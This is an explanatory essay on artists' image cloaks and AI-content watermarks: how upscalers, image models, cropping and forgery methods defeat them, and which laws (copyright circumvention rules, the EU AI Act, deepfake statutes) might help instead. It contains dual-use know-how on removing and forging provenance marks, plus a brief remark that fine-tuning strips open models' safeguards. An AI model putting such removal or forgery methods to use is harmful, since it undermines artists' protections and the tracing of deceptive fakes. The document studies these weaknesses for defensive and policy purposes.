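An update to Glaze protects new artworks, just as an antivirus update stops new infections, but the comparison works badly for pictures already published. Hönig's team argue that no update can protect the copies that others already hold, and that replacing the picture online may not help either, since an internet archive may still have the earlier version. A published cloaked picture is more like an encrypted letter that somebody copies today and reads once the code is broken.

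Cloaking a picture again helps if nobody has copied it yet, or if the next attacker finds only the new version. But someone who kept the old version may then have two versions to compare.

Hönig and colleagues also point out that cloaks make the published art look worse, whether or not the protection works. According to the Glaze developers, the changes are most visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, where noisy upscaling also works best. So artists who work in these styles may get the weakest protection even though their art is the most visibly altered.

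### When a tool leads people to publish more

The argument about false confidence depends on numbers that neither side provides, but an example with assumed ones shows how it works. Suppose the woman with the portrait would publish 100 pictures without a cloaking tool, and the expected harm from each is 1 unit. The tool prevents a share v of the harm, but because she trusts it, she publishes k extra pictures. Her total harm is then

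(100 + k) × (1 − v)

instead of 100. The tool leaves her with more harm than before if k is greater than 100 × v / (1 − v).

The share v depends on when the harm would happen. Suppose a cloak works perfectly until somebody breaks it, and the chance of that is 20% each year. If a picture can do harm only in its first year, the cloak prevents 80% of it. If the harm is spread evenly over ten years, as with lost commissions, the cloak prevents 80% in the first year, 64% in the second and so on, or 36% on average. But some harm needs to happen only once. A stalker with a stored copy, for example, may need to identify the person pictured only once and can wait until the cloak fails. The chance that it lasts all ten years is 11%.

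| When the harm happens | Share prevented | Extra pictures that cancel the benefit | The same, if the cloak never stops half the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the first year | 80% | 400 | 67 |
| Evenly over ten years | 36% | 56 | 22 |
| Once, whenever the cloak fails | 11% | 12 | 6 |

In the second row, 30 extra pictures would still leave her better off, with a harm of 130 × 0.64, or about 83. With 80 extra pictures, the harm would be about 115. The last column allows for determined attackers, who can get past the cloak from the start. If they cause half the harm, even 30 extra pictures are too many in that row.

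The pictures people hold back are probably more sensitive than the ones they publish anyway. If each extra picture can do three times as much harm, all the limits fall to a third, so 56 becomes about 19. But harm doesn't always add up picture by picture. One readable photograph may be enough for a face recogniser, so the hundred-and-first may add little harm.

The calculation also leaves out her reason for publishing. Suppose a picture is worth 0.5 units to her, perhaps because it might bring in work. Without a cloak, she doesn't publish it, since the expected harm is 1. If she believes the cloak prevents 80% of the harm, she expects a harm of 0.2 and publishes. If it really prevents 36%, the harm is 0.64 and she is worse off by 0.14. If she had known the true figure, she would have kept that picture back and still had some protection for the other hundred. Apart from the effort and the loss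 of picture quality, then, the tool harms her only if she overestimates how well it works.

What developers tell their users therefore matters. The Glaze website says that the tool isn't permanent and names two published attacks on it. The same page lists seven ordinary kinds of processing, from screenshots to added noise, and says that none of them breaks Glaze. An artist who reads the page could come away either cautious or reassured.

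### Casual attackers and deterrence

The best argument for using a cloak that may not last is that it protects against casual attackers. In Hönig's study, all three cloaks had a clear effect when the attacker did nothing to counter them. A temporary cloak is more useful to someone who wants to stop a classmate from making a fake this week than to someone who wants to stay out of a police database for life. Against casual attackers, an older cloak like AdvDM may be a better choice than BlurGuard.

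This advantage is likely to shrink because ordinary image models are making cloaks easy to remove. A casual attacker may soon remove one without meaning to, if their software enhances every picture loaded into it.

Nightshade is instead meant to make it risky for companies to use artists' pictures without permission. Shawn Shan, who led the work, told Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that artists can't stop a company from taking their pictures, but can alter them so that training on them damages the company's model. This should give companies a reason to work with artists. Shan accepted that the tool came too late for pictures companies had already collected, and that companies might learn to detect the poisoned ones. He counted detection as a partial success, because a company that filters out the poisoned pictures isn't training on them.

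A cloak can deter companies without lasting for decades, as long as they can't be sure they have found and neutralised every poisoned picture before they train a model. LightShed has weakened this deterrent considerably. If companies discarded the pictures it detects, artists would still get what Shan wanted, but a company that trusts LightShed to remove the changes has no reason to discard them.

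## Do watermarks and tracing marks weaken in the same way?

Some marks only help people find out where a file came from, or whether AI made it, and don't prevent anyone from using it. Like cloaks, these marks don't change after publication, and image models can remove many of them. But losing a mark does less damage than losing a cloak, and people can improve their methods for detecting the marks later.

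### Three ways to show where a file came from

A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, and software called a detector searches for it. AI companies add watermarks to their generators' output, and photographers can add them to their own pictures.

A tracing mark is a watermark meant to survive training. An artist adds it to her pictures, and a model fine-tuned on them should learn to reproduce it. If she suspects someone has copied her style, she can check the imitations for the mark.

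Signed metadata is a record that travels with the file and lists, for example, the camera or program that made it and any later edits. A digital signature reveals whether anyone has changed the record, which makes it hard to forge. The main standard is C2PA, which most people know as Content Credentials. The record is easily lost, however. Social media platforms routinely strip it from uploads, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), and a screenshot doesn't copy it. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) therefore treats metadata and watermarks as complementary. The metadata records where the picture came from, and the watermark can preserve that information in copies that lack the metadata.

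### Why losing a mark does less harm

Suppose the woman with the portrait adds a cloak, a watermark and a tracing mark to it in 2026, and someone removes all three with software in 2031. A recogniser may then identify her, because the cloak is gone. She also loses the marks as evidence that the picture was hers or that a model learned from it. Losing that evidence could matter a lot in a dispute, but it doesn't make her easier to imitate, because the marks never prevented imitation.

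The order of moves is also a little better. The attacker still chooses a removal method after she has published the file, but whoever checks the file moves after the attacker. A better detector may find faint traces of a mark that an older one missed, or recognise that someone has tried to remove it. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that looks for signs of removal. It caught over 90% of the cleaned pictures for one watermark, with few false alarms, but was less reliable for others. But no detector can find a signal that has gone completely, and signs of removal don't show where a picture came from.

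### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A watermark detector gives each picture a score and applies a threshold, much as a face recogniser does. Researchers first fix the false-alarm rate, the share of unmarked pictures that the detector may flag, and then measure how many marked pictures it finds. A website that checks ten million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag 10,000 at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but 100 at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The stricter rate needs a higher threshold, so the detector finds fewer marked pictures and the same mark looks more fragile.

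Pleimling and colleagues used ordinary image models to clean protected pictures. They tested four marks at four different rates. All four were detected perfectly before any cleaning.

| Mark | False-alarm rate | Found after FLUX.1 | Found after another treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRC (watermark) | 1 in 100,000 | 25.8% | 0% (Stable Diffusion XL) |
| VINE (watermark) | 1 in 1,000 | 87.8% | 6.6% (trimming the edges) |
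| Tree-Ring (watermark) | 1 in 100 | 79% | 18% (a specialised remover plus trimming) |
| SIREN (tracing mark) | 1 in a billion | 1.6% | 0% (Stable Diffusion XL) |

PRC adds its watermark before the image is generated, using a secret key to choose which values in the generator's starting noise are positive and which are negative. The pattern looks random to anyone without the key. The detector runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, then compares the signs of its values with the secret pattern.

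After FLUX.1, the detector still found the PRC watermark in about 129 of 500 pictures, or about 26%. The team gave 100 of these to GPT-4o, and overall detection fell to 30 pictures, or 6%. If the other 29 are counted as still marked, GPT-4o removed the watermark from 99 of the 100. But PRC was already vulnerable to older methods. A purification method from 2022 cut detection to 28%, though it distorted the pictures more than FLUX.1 did. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the image models, left 88% of the marks detectable.

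VINE's coarse signal held up fairly well against FLUX.1. Cropping destroyed most of the signal, but this was because much of it lay along the picture's edges, not because AI had improved.

For SIREN, the team fine-tuned a generator on 819 marked pictures of Pokémon and checked 1,000 of its pictures. The detector traced all of them to the marked set, but only 1.6% when FLUX.1 had cleaned the training pictures first. At a false-alarm rate of one in a billion, even one detection should almost never occur by chance. If that rate holds in practice, an artist who can get many pictures out of a suspected model might still have good evidence. When Stable Diffusion XL did the cleaning, the detector found nothing. For the version built to survive cleaning, detection fell from 99% to 0%.

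### Can any watermark be strong?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without clearly damaging the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed output is as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can lead to almost any other good output.

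An attacker in this position keeps making changes and discards those that lower the quality. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice from all the good outputs. So, roughly,

chance that the detector flags the result = share of all good outputs that it flags

This share has to be small, or the detector would constantly raise false alarms. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor a model as good as the one that made the output. Zhang and Edelman's team expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, partly because better models judge quality better. They also point out that if a request has only one good answer, the generator cannot add a mark.

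The proof assumes an attacker who will accept any equally good output. This assumption fits a propagandist who needs a convincing fake better than it fits someone who wants the woman's own portrait, because many small changes could turn the portrait into a picture of somebody else. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for marks on AI-generated pictures than for marks people put on their own work.

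### How much change a mark can survive

In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) quantify the limit on how much alteration marks like PRC can survive. If the hidden pattern uses an alphabet of q symbols, no detector can stay reliable against an attacker who can independently change more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the pattern's symbols. A pattern of only plus and minus signs has q = 2, so the limit is one half.

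For example, suppose the pattern has 10,000 signs. An unmarked picture matches about 5,000 of them by chance, with a standard deviation of 50.

| Signs changed | Signs that still match | Standard deviations above chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 40% | 6,000 | 20 |
| 49% | 5,100 | 2 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0 |

When 40% of the signs are flipped, the mark is still unmistakable. At 49% it is hard to tell from chance, but a pattern 100 times as long would restore the gap to 20 standard deviations. At 50% making the pattern longer doesn't help, because the signs no longer carry information about it. Francati's team also constructed codes that work at any rate below the limit, so the limit can't be lowered.

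The team found that attackers can consistently erase the PRC mark just by cropping and resizing the image. This routine edit changed about half of the mark's signs but left the picture looking much the same.

Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, trace this weakness to the way such marks are read. Running the generator backwards magnifies small differences between pictures. They derive a condition under which a mark is sure to survive an edit:

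L ≤ R / (m × r) − 1

Here L is the most that the edit can magnify a difference between two pictures, and m is the same figure for generating a picture and running the generator backwards. R is the largest error the detector tolerates, and r is the error present even in an unedited picture. A lower false-alarm rate requires a smaller R, so fewer edits meet the condition. An edit that fails it may still leave the mark readable, because the formula only shows when designers can guarantee that the mark survives. A smaller m would help, but Yeh's team say it would also make the generator's pictures less varied.

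Cropping a picture shifts the signal as well as disturbing it, so a later detector that tried different alignments might recover some of these marks. Several newer schemes in Yeh's comparison already include a module that corrects for changes to the picture.

### SynthID outside the laboratory

More than 180 billion pieces of content carry Google's SynthID watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Since 7 October 2026, anyone has been able to check a file with Google's free detector. The detector also covers OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple's models should follow soon.

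Google's SynthID watermark survives ordinary handling well. A hoax picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms as screenshots, and the watermark still showed that it was AI-generated, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

Cao's team also tried to remove SynthID deliberately, using nine methods on 20 pictures. Eight methods removed it from every picture, and one older method removed it from none. The sample is small, and the team checked the results by asking Gemini, Google's chatbot. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) found that Gemini kept repeating its answer about the first file in a chat when users uploaded others. Google said in July that it had fixed this. If the team checked all the pictures for each method in a single chat before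 then, the fault alone could have produced these all-or-nothing results.

Gemini had made other mistakes too. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked it three times about a doctored picture the White House had posted. Gemini first said that someone had manipulated the picture with Google's AI, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI hadn't made it.

Opening the detector to the public also helps attackers, because they can check whether they have removed a mark and try again if they haven't.

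### What a missing or forged mark can tell you

SynthID's detector identifies only content that carries a SynthID watermark, as ADM+S Centre's *Google’s SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* explains. Pictures from open models and from companies that don't use SynthID usually have no such mark. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that even some edits made with Google's own tool, such as changing the colour of a small flower, may be too small to mark.

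Suppose half of 1,000 suspicious pictures are fakes. If 60% of the fakes come from tools that add a watermark, and 95% of those marks survive, the detector finds 500 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 285 fakes. The other 215 are among the 715 pictures without a detectable mark, so an unmarked picture still has a 30% chance of being fake. People who want to deceive have a reason to avoid tools that add watermarks. If only 20% of the fakes come from such tools, that chance rises to 45%, only slightly below the 50% before the check.

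The presence of a mark can also mislead. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google later updated the tool. Even a correct label doesn't show how much AI changed, since Google also marks real photographs edited with its AI tools.

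Forgery is more worrying. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes methods for copying a valid watermark onto an unmarked picture, including one that needs only a single marked picture. A politician's supporters could use this to make a genuine, embarrassing photograph look like an AI fake. Weatherbed reports in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that a software developer claims to be able to insert SynthID marks into other works, though Google denies this. A better detector doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a good forgery contains the signal that the detector is built to find. Signed metadata is safer because a forger would need the signer's secret key.

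### The case for marks that only work on some people

Zhang and Edelman's team call a watermark weak if it resists only a specified set of changes, but they still consider weak watermarks useful. A company that wants to keep AI-generated pictures out of its training data has no reason to remove the watermarks it uses to identify them. Watermarks can also make spreading misinformation less convenient, even if they don't stop a determined person.

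Many people who spread fakes don't try hard to hide where they came from. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reported on a fake picture of the British home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a headscarf, which circulated in September 2026. Its SynthID mark showed that it came from OpenAI's tools. Whoever made it either didn't know about the mark or didn't bother to remove it.

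Temporary protection is easier to justify for watermarks than for cloaks. An attacker can store a cloaked portrait and wait for better software, but a watermark that exposes a hoax within a week of its release has already served most of its purpose. Watermarks can still do harm if viewers assume unmarked pictures are genuine, so public detectors should make clear that "no watermark found" doesn't mean "not AI".

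### What the law now requires

The European Union and California now require marks on AI-generated content. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has imposed these duties since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Providers of generators must mark their output in a form that machines can detect. Those who use the generators must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) explains.

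Article 50 doesn't specify how robust a watermark must be, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Under a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in June 2026, marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. If no single existing technique meets all four requirements, providers have to combine several. The law firm Freshfields says this means at least two layers of machine-readable marking in practice. Signed metadata and a watermark would be an obvious pair, since each can survive some things that destroy the other.

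California's duties also began on 2 August 2026, after the state delayed them from January to match the EU's timetable, according to the National Law Review. They cover services with more than one million monthly users that make or alter images, video or audio, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports. These services must add a hidden mark, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires the hidden mark to be permanent or extremely hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. If Zhang and Edelman's team are right about strong watermarks, that qualification matters a lot, because a provider can't promise permanence against a determined attacker. But it can reasonably be expected to use a mark that survives screenshots and cropping.

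*California Assembly Bill 853* also requires large online platforms in California to check, from January 2027, whether the content they distribute carries standard provenance data. From 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must let users add a hidden mark to what they record. The woman could then show where a new portrait came from, instead of relying on the absence of an AI watermark.

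## What should consent and misuse rules rely on if cloaks expire?

If someone learns to remove the cloak from the woman's portrait, she can't protect the copies that other people already have, but she may still have some control over how people use them. In 2031 she could ask a website to take down a fake made from the portrait, or use a law passed after she posted the picture to sue whoever made the fake.

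Nobody can change a cloak once the file carrying it is published, but laws, licences, platforms' removal rules and the safeguards in online AI services can be tightened later and applied to old files too. This removes much of the defender's disadvantage of having to act first. But these protections depend on other people. A law works only on people who obey it or can be found, whereas a cloak works on any model it misleads, whoever is running it. Governments can also repeal laws, and platforms can relax their policies, without asking the people they protect.

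A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can change its safety filters overnight, but if it lets people download the model, they can keep the old copy and train it further until the safeguards are gone. The developer of an open model, like someone who cloaks a portrait, therefore has to choose a defence before attackers choose a method.

### Can a broken cloak still count as a refusal?

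A cloak that no longer works might still show that the owner objected. Shan and colleagues think applying Glaze likely counts as an explicit opt-out from AI training. Plagiarism Today's *Poisoning the AI Well* argues that the same is true of Nightshade, even if companies find an easy way to detect it.

On this view, it helps if a cloak is easy to detect. A company that runs a detector as reliable as LightShed can hardly claim it didn't know the artist objected. *Nightshade* (2023), which introduced the tool of that name, suggests that detecting protected pictures would act as a "do-not-train" filter.

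But a cloak is a poor way to communicate an objection, because only someone who runs the right detector will notice it. It also doesn't show who objects or to what. Someone who used Fawkes in 2021 wanted to avoid face recognition, and may never have thought about image generators. Purification removes the notice along with the protection, so the next person to receive the file sees an ordinary picture. And since most people never cloak anything, a rule that treated cloaks as refusals would have to make clear that leaving a picture uncloaked doesn't imply consent.

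A written refusal avoids most of these problems. It can sit in the file's metadata, on a website or in a public register, and the owner can change the website or register entry after publication. In *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, Spawning got around an early version of Glaze in less than an hour and compared cloaking with its own register, which held opt-outs for 80 million images. Glaze took about 20 minutes per image on a fast laptop, so cloaking that many would have taken one machine about 3,000 years, and artists would have had to repeat the work each time someone broke the cloak. Spawning was promoting its own service, and Glaze has become faster since, but the difference in effort is still very large.

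Opt-out registers have limits too. Spawning's register identified images by their links, so it didn't automatically cover a copy at another address. It also relied on companies to honour it. Yacura (2024) points out in *Self-Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* that OpenAI's opt-out form covers only "future" datasets. An artist can revise her refusal at any time, but that doesn't change a model that has already learned from her work.

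A cloak could still be useful as evidence. If a company's stored copy has one, the company can't easily argue that the owner objected only after it made the copy.

### Is removing a cloak illegal circumvention?

Shan's team also raise the question of whether American law already forbids people to remove Glaze. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 to protect digital locks, treats two kinds of lock differently. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, explains the difference in a case about the music generator Suno:

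- An access control stands between people and the work. Bypassing it is unlawful in itself, and so is supplying tools designed for that.
- A copy control lets people see or hear the work but restricts copying or other uses. Supplying tools designed to bypass it is unlawful, but bypassing it isn't.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* adds that whatever someone does after bypassing a copy control may still infringe copyright.

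To count as an access control, a measure must ordinarily require authorised information, or an authorised process or treatment, before anyone can reach the work. It doesn't have to keep everyone out. DVD encryption counts even though anyone can buy a player, but a measure that blocks one route to the work and leaves another open does not.

A cloak has trouble meeting this test because anyone can open the cloaked portrait in a browser without a key. The closest comparison may be robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. In December 2025 a New York judge compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn, as Sookman (2025) explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. A cloak does more than a sign because it interferes with what a model learns, but only after the company has the file. Artists would have to persuade a court that "access"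 includes a model's ability to learn from the picture.

Plaintiffs have done better where software had to get past a barrier to download something. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026) counts more than twenty lawsuits over scraped YouTube videos and other web data by May 2026. The record companies suing Suno say YouTube encrypts the hidden address of each file, and that Suno used software to get around this. Judge Saylor let them add the claim, but left open whether the encryption controls access or only copying. In a similar case against the music generator Udio, Judge Hellerstein (2026) also let the claim go ahead. A New York judge did the same in November in a case against a video generator, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. A cloaked portrait has no such hidden address or encryption, but none of these cases is about cloaks, so how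 a court would treat one remains uncertain.

A cloak might instead count as a copy control, which under the statute reprinted in *Casebook Chapter Fifteen* must limit the exercise of one of the copyright owner's rights. Legal experts quoted in TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* pointed out that copyright protects a particular work, not the artist's style. Glaze guards mainly against imitation of style, which copyright therefore doesn't forbid. PhotoGuard seems a better fit, since copyright owners control adapted versions of their pictures and an AI edit may be one. But the owner is usually the photographer, so the woman can't make this argument unless she took the portrait herself or acquired the rights.

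In July 2026, a judge dismissed Google's claims against a company that scraped its search results, partly because Google hadn't shown that it built its barrier with the copyright owners' authority. Google may refile, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*. An artist who owns the copyright in the paintings she cloaks wouldn't have this problem.

Even if a cloak did count as a copy control, the law would apply only to people who supply tools for removing it. According to *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), the ban covers only special-purpose tools. It might cover a program sold to strip Glaze, but probably not an ordinary upscaler or image model that can also remove it. Pleimling and colleagues found that such models can already remove several kinds of protection, so the ban would miss many of the tools that work.

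### Does the legal protection expire with the cloak?

Section 1201 protects only measures that work "effectively", which seems to exclude a broken cloak. Chambers describes a similar question about CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. In 2007 a court accepted a CAPTCHA as an effective control because bots couldn't solve it. AI agents increasingly can, and nobody knows whether later courts will reach the same conclusion.

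However, the definition depends on how a measure ordinarily operates, not on how hard it is to defeat. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft, says that courts had accepted remarkably weak measures. This is sensible, because a law against breaking locks would achieve little if it covered only locks that nobody could break. A cloak's failure against newer models might therefore not decide the case. The bigger obstacle is that people could freely open the cloaked file from the start.

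European law is somewhat broader. The EU's 2001 copyright directive forbids circumventing copy controls as well as access controls, and it lists "transformation of the work" as an example of protection. But the transformation has to achieve its protective purpose, and a company could argue that a cloak doesn't do so if an ordinary image editor can remove it.

Extending circumvention law to cloaks could also make testing them legally risky. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), researchers who attack machine-learning systems are already among those at greatest legal risk, and the official exemptions cover circumvention but not sharing the tools used for it. If cloaks counted as locks, teams like Hönig's might hesitate to test them and publish their code. People would then keep relying on cloaks that only their developers had tested.

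Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) raises a different objection, that copyright owners would gain a way to block uses that copyright law allows. Artists may not share this concern, since Authors Alliance favours treating AI training as lawful. But the same rule could also stop a critic or a teacher from using a cloaked picture.

### Is a cloak copyright information?

Section 1202 of the same statute protects copyright information, such as the author's name or the terms of a licence, against deliberate removal. Plagiarism Today suggests that removing Nightshade could break this rule if the cloak counts as such information. That reading seems weak, because Nightshade's changes contain neither a name nor any terms. Signed metadata that names the artist and forbids training fits the section's definition much better.

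Courts have also set limits on these claims. Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, describes a recent series of cases in which owners use section 1202 against AI companies. In the best known, programmers complained that OpenAI's and Microsoft's models produced code similar to theirs without their copyright notices. Many courts apply the section only when someone removes the information from an existing work, not when it's missing from a new one, according to EFF (2025), a digital rights group. In September 2026 the appeals court for the western states rejected the programmers' claim, as Mullin (2026) reports in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. (Mullin writes for EFF, which had filed a brief on the winning side.)

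An imitation of an artist's style is also a new work, so she would have little basis for suing over the absence of her name. She would have a better case if a company stripped the notice from its stored copy of her painting. In the robots.txt case, the publisher's claim that OpenAI had done this to its articles survived an early motion to dismiss.

Someone who sues over the removal of a hidden mark would still have to prove intent. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc* reports an appeals ruling in which a photographer lost for lack of such evidence. The requirement could protect somebody whose software removes every hidden mark automatically.

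### Opt-outs in Europe, fair use in America

EU law gives legal effect to a written refusal. Under the 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means for online content. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

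What counts as machine-readable can change with technology. In a case about pictures that the German organisation LAION collected in 2021, a Hamburg appeals court ruled in December 2025 that a refusal in ordinary words on a website wasn't enough, because the photographer hadn't shown that software of that time could understand it. Today's language models read such sentences easily, so the same words might well count now. Progress in AI therefore tends to strengthen written refusals and weaken cloaks. A cloak might qualify too if developers agreed on what it meant and routinely checked for it, but a standard text signal is much simpler.

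American copyright law gives owners no general right to opt out of AI training. Whether a company may train on a work without permission depends mostly on fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses based on factors such as their purpose and effect on the market. If training is fair use, even a clear refusal from the owner doesn't make it unlawful.

US courts haven't settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Two California judges found fair use in AI training cases in June 2025, though one said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a rival's case summaries to train a legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so its ruling doesn't settle the question for image generators.

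This uncertainty is one reason some artists prefer cloaks to waiting for the courts. Ben Zhao told Scientific American that Nightshade could push companies towards paying for licences. A licence can name permitted uses and end after a set time, and the two sides can renegotiate it when technology changes. But artists get these terms only if a company thinks it needs their permission.

### Face recognition and the case of Clearview AI

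Laws on biometric data often require companies to ask permission first, instead of requiring people to object. Under an Illinois law from 2008, a private company must tell people and get their written permission before it collects a scan of their face geometry, and people can sue if it doesn't. People don't need to cloak their photos or object to benefit from such a law, and better recognisers don't weaken it.

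The main test is Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from the web and sold face searches to the police and other customers. In a 2022 settlement under the Illinois law, it agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed not to sell access to police and other state or local agencies in Illinois for five years. In 2025 a judge approved a separate settlement that gave the affected people a 23% stake in the company, so their compensation depends on its success.

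European regulators have gone further, but collecting fines from a company without offices or customers in Europe remains difficult. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, after several other authorities had fined it. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned systems that build face databases through untargeted scraping, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

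A law can also require companies to delete what they hold, which no cloak can do. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face embeddings it had made without consent and the recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. In the dynamic game described by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, whoever trains the recogniser wins by storing old pictures until a better model comes out. An enforceable duty to delete those pictures would prevent this. But regulators have to find the copies first, and they can't easily check that a company kept none.

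### Which fakes are unlawful, and whom do the rules bind?

The most useful laws on fakes cover what people do with somebody's face, voice or body. They apply regardless of which model made the fake or whether the original was cloaked.

| Rule | What it covers | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | People who publish them, and platforms that host users' content |
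| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness | Those who use it, and suppliers of tools made mainly for this purpose |
| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | Unauthorised digital replicas of a voice or visual likeness | Makers, distributors, and platforms that know of a replica |
| Denmark's proposal (2025) | Realistic AI imitations of a person's face, body or voice, shared without consent | People who share them, and platforms that host them |
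| EU ban on "nudification" apps (December 2026) | AI apps that make fake nude images of people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Mainly companies that supply or professionally use such systems |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty. The act covers publishing and threats to publish, but not making a fake and keeping it private. It also doesn't cover a fake that shows someone fully clothed at a political rally.

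The ELVIS Act covers more kinds of fakes, but it is only a Tennessee law. It applies to suppliers of software whose main purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. This provision has the same gap as the ban on circumvention tools, since a general voice-cloning program has many lawful uses.

NO FAKES would extend protection to the whole country. Donaldson (2026) describes it in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* as a new federal right for every individual to control digital replicas of themselves. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. It was placed on the Senate calendar six days later, the latest step listed in Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*. According to the law firm CMS, individual violators would owe $5,000 per work and companies $25,000, while an online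 service could owe up to $750,000 per replica.

The bill would also require a licence to use a living person's likeness to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. Someone who licenses her voice at 20 could therefore decide again by 30, when cloning may be much more capable.

Three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns at the committee meeting, and Alex Padilla, a Democrat, pointed to the burden on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. A platform that faces large penalties may remove a lawful parody rather than risk a dispute. Denmark's proposal would allow parody and satire, but somebody would still have to decide which works qualify.

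The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban acts earlier than a removal rule because it targets the supply of the apps, before anyone has made a picture. But the AI Act doesn't generally regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead.

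### Where the law fails too

Radiya-Dixit's team conclude that people need laws instead of technical protection against face recognition. This is persuasive for the case they studied. A company that runs a large face database can store pictures for years and hire people to defeat cloaks, so cloaks are least effective against it. Laws are most effective against the same kind of company because it has a name, customers and money, so regulators can usually find it.

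The argument applies less well to fakes and cloned voices. Someone who posts a fake through an anonymous account may be impossible to identify. A rule that binds the platform can still get the picture removed, so the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline may matter more to many victims than its criminal penalties. But a picture can spread through a school within two days, and the rule does little about copies on people's phones or on foreign sites that ignore American law.

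Open models are even harder to regulate. A government can order a service to block certain requests and punish companies that distribute a model made for abuse, but it can't recall the copies of a general model that people have already downloaded. Circumvention law also doesn't help much when users remove a model's safeguards. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the US Copyright Office takes the view that bypassing safeguards, or fine-tuning a model to avoid them, isn't circumvention under section 1201.

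Neither a cloak nor a law offers much protection against an anonymous stranger with an open model and some skill. Both may help against a classmate, since a cloak might spoil the first attempt and the school or the police can probably find out who made the fake. A cloak also requires no complaint or lawyer, which matters to people who can't afford to sue or who live in a country without such laws. There is a good case for relying mainly on law, but cloaks may still be useful in the meantime.

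### What the FTC asked of voice protection

The FTC ran a contest in January 2024 for ideas against harmful voice cloning. Entries could try to prevent unauthorised cloning, detect it as it happens, or check recordings afterwards. The FTC's rules divided 100 points among three questions:

| Question | Points |
| --- | --- |
| How well does it work, and how feasible is it? | 50 |
| Does it put responsibility on companies and keep the burden on consumers low? | 20 |
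| Can it adapt as cloning technology and attackers change? | 30 |

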